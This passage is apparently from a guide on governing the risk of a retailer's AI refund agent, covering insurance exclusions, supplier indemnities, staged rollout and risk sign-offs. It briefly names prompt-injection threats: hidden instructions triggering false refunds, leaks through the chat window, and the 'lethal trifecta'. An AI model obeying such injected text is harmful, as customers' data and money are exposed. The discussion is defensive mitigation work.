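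An incident should trigger a review even if it causes no loss, for example when the software blocks an attempt to open 500 records. An incident at another company that uses the same model is also relevant. NIST's monitoring plans include a way for users to appeal a decision. A sudden rise in appeals may be the first sign that an update has gone wrong.

The remaining triggers come from the estimate. If the retailer's number of customers doubled, a breach might cost twice as much. The retailer should also review the decision if its insurer changes the policy, because the chief executive may have accepted the risk on the assumption that insurance would pay.

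### Insurance and its AI exclusions

Suppose the retailer buys a policy for $180,000 a year that pays up to $3 million after the first $500,000 of a loss. With a 4% annual probability of a $5 million breach, the expected payout is $120,000 a year. The retailer pays $60,000 a year more than it expects to get back, but reduces its worst loss from $5 million to $2 million. The policy doesn't make a breach less likely, so the retailer can't use it to meet the 5% cap.

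The policy is worth much less if the insurer might reject the claim. With a 30% chance of rejection, the expected payment falls to $84,000, and the retailer could still face the full $5 million. Rejection is a realistic concern because insurers have not settled how to treat AI. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) finds that some exclude it, while others add special terms, cover it explicitly or don't mention it in their policies.

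The exclusions receive the most attention. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not add it to every customer's policy. In Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use the new standard exclusions immediately. Testudo sells cover for the resulting gap. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far.

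The standard exclusions cover bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Most of the refund agent's potential losses are stolen money and the cost of a data breach, which the retailer would more likely claim under a crime or cyber policy. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to other kinds of policy. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley already applies to AI use "by any person or entity". Read literally, that wording might let the insurer reject a claim in which the only AI involved was the attacker's.

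Many older insurance policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this could lead to disputed claims. A cyber policy might cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System", but it is unclear whether prompt injection counts when the attacker only typed into a public chat window. The retailer might win this argument, because ambiguous wording counts against the insurer (National Law Review, *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*). However, the retailer would still have to pay for the breach during the dispute.

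*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were claims of cover, 27.5% were silent or unclear, and 19.7% were exclusions. The share with real cover is probably lower than 52.7%, because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it.

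They found no insurance product that explicitly covers the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. They recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance. The refund agent needs to read private orders and untrusted notes, so the retailer should prevent it from sending anything to anyone except the signed-in customer.

Explicit AI cover can have gaps too. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so an automatic update by the supplier might end the cover. Others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could include any large language model. The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy would pay for three events: a false refund caused by hidden instructions, a leak through the chat window, and a mistake the agent makes with no attacker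 involved.

There is little evidence of how insurers will respond to such claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few. Doyle opposes broad exclusions, and brokers have an interest in keeping policies useful enough to sell, but the small number of claims gives insurers little data for setting prices.

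### The contract with the model supplier

A contract can transfer some losses to the supplier through an indemnity, a promise to compensate the retailer for certain claims. The indemnity's value depends heavily on the limit on the supplier's liability. If the retailer pays $120,000 a year for the model and the contract limits compensation to one year's fees, the retailer can recover at most 2.4% of the losses from a $5 million breach. The supplier has a reasonable argument for refusing to pay more, since the retailer decided which tools to connect.

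An indemnity is least reliable when a faulty update harms many of the supplier's customers at once. If 10,000 companies each claimed $1 million, the supplier would owe $10 billion. Insurers have the same problem, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one model fails. The retailer should therefore be able to operate without the supplier for a while, for example by switching to a web form and human staff. NIST recommends such contingency plans for high-risk systems from other companies.

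Practical contract terms may help the retailer more than an indemnity it can rarely use. It could ask for 30 days' notice before the supplier replaces a model, access to the old version during that time, and notice of a security incident within 24 hours. The contract should also specify how long the supplier keeps customers' chats and whether the retailer may run penetration tests. A small customer probably can't negotiate all of this, but it can compare standard terms before choosing a supplier.

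### Releasing the agent in stages

The retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day. It could give the agent 1% of them for 15 days, then 10% for another 15, and all of them after that. If the agent made no serious mistakes on the 300 requests in the first stage, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its error rate at about 1%. If it also made none on the 3,000 requests in the second stage, the bound would be about 0.1%. Neither bound covers a skilled attacker, who may wait for the full release.

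The stages also limit the damage, but only if the agent's access grows with the number of customers it serves. If it serves 1% of customers but can open every record, an attacker in that 1% could steal the whole database. The retailer should restrict the agent to the selected customers' records. It should also choose those customers at random, since volunteers may be unusually patient or good with computers.

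The retailer can also introduce permissions gradually. At first, the agent might only report an order's status. It could then draft refunds for staff to approve, and later pay refunds of up to $50 itself. Before each step, the retailer should write down what would stop the release, such as the agent opening even one record that belongs to another customer, or staff failing to answer an alert within 30 minutes.

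The system would save $4 million a year, so the two stages would delay about $310,000 of savings. If the 4% estimate is right, the expected harm from a month of full operation is about $160,000, including customers' losses, so the delay costs more than it could prevent. But if the real probability is 30%, the expected harm is about $1.2 million. A staged release therefore mainly protects against a bad estimate, and the retailer could shorten it when adding a minor feature to a system it already understands.

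A frontier developer that first releases a model to a small group has time to find misuse before millions of people have access. This staged release does much less to prevent theft of the weights, which depends on who can reach the servers.

### How sign-offs go wrong

A company might change its risk tolerance after seeing its test results. Suppose the retailer's tests show that C's breach probability is 8% and D's is 4%. Keeping the 5% cap would now cost another $3.2 million a year, so someone will probably argue that 8% was always reasonable. They may be right, because D costs far more than it would save the retailer in its own losses. But the cap won't limit risk if the retailer raises it whenever it becomes expensive to meet. If it raises the cap, the retailer should keep the original in the record, explain the change and have someone above the project approve it. Bampton (2025) quotes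 the judgment behind ALARP, which required the owner to weigh cost against risk "at a point of time anterior to the accident".

Exceptions that never expire raise the risk more gradually. Ten temporary exceptions that each add half a percentage point to the breach probability would raise it from 4% to 9%, although no single exception looks important. Reminders are easy to ignore, so the software should end each exception automatically unless someone renews it. Anyone who asks for a renewal should have to show the resulting total breach probability.

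Another common failure is to let someone accept a risk when somebody else would bear the loss. If the head of customer service gets credit for the $4 million in savings, pays for the safeguards and would pay nothing after a breach, the best choice for that department is no safeguards. A security lead who would be blamed for a breach but doesn't pay for the safeguards might prefer D. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out such conflicts between senior management and the head of security. The chief executive is a better choice to sign because the company's budget includes the cost of both the safeguards and a breach.

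Even the chief executive doesn't bear the customers' $45 million loss. The retailer could take on part of it by promising in advance to pay each affected customer $10 after a serious breach. With two million customers, a breach would then cost the retailer $25 million instead of $5 million. Tier C would replace tier B as the option with the lowest total cost to the retailer, so the chief executive would have a financial reason to choose the safer tier. The retailer would have to check its insurance before making the promise, because some policies exclude liabilities that a company takes on by contract.
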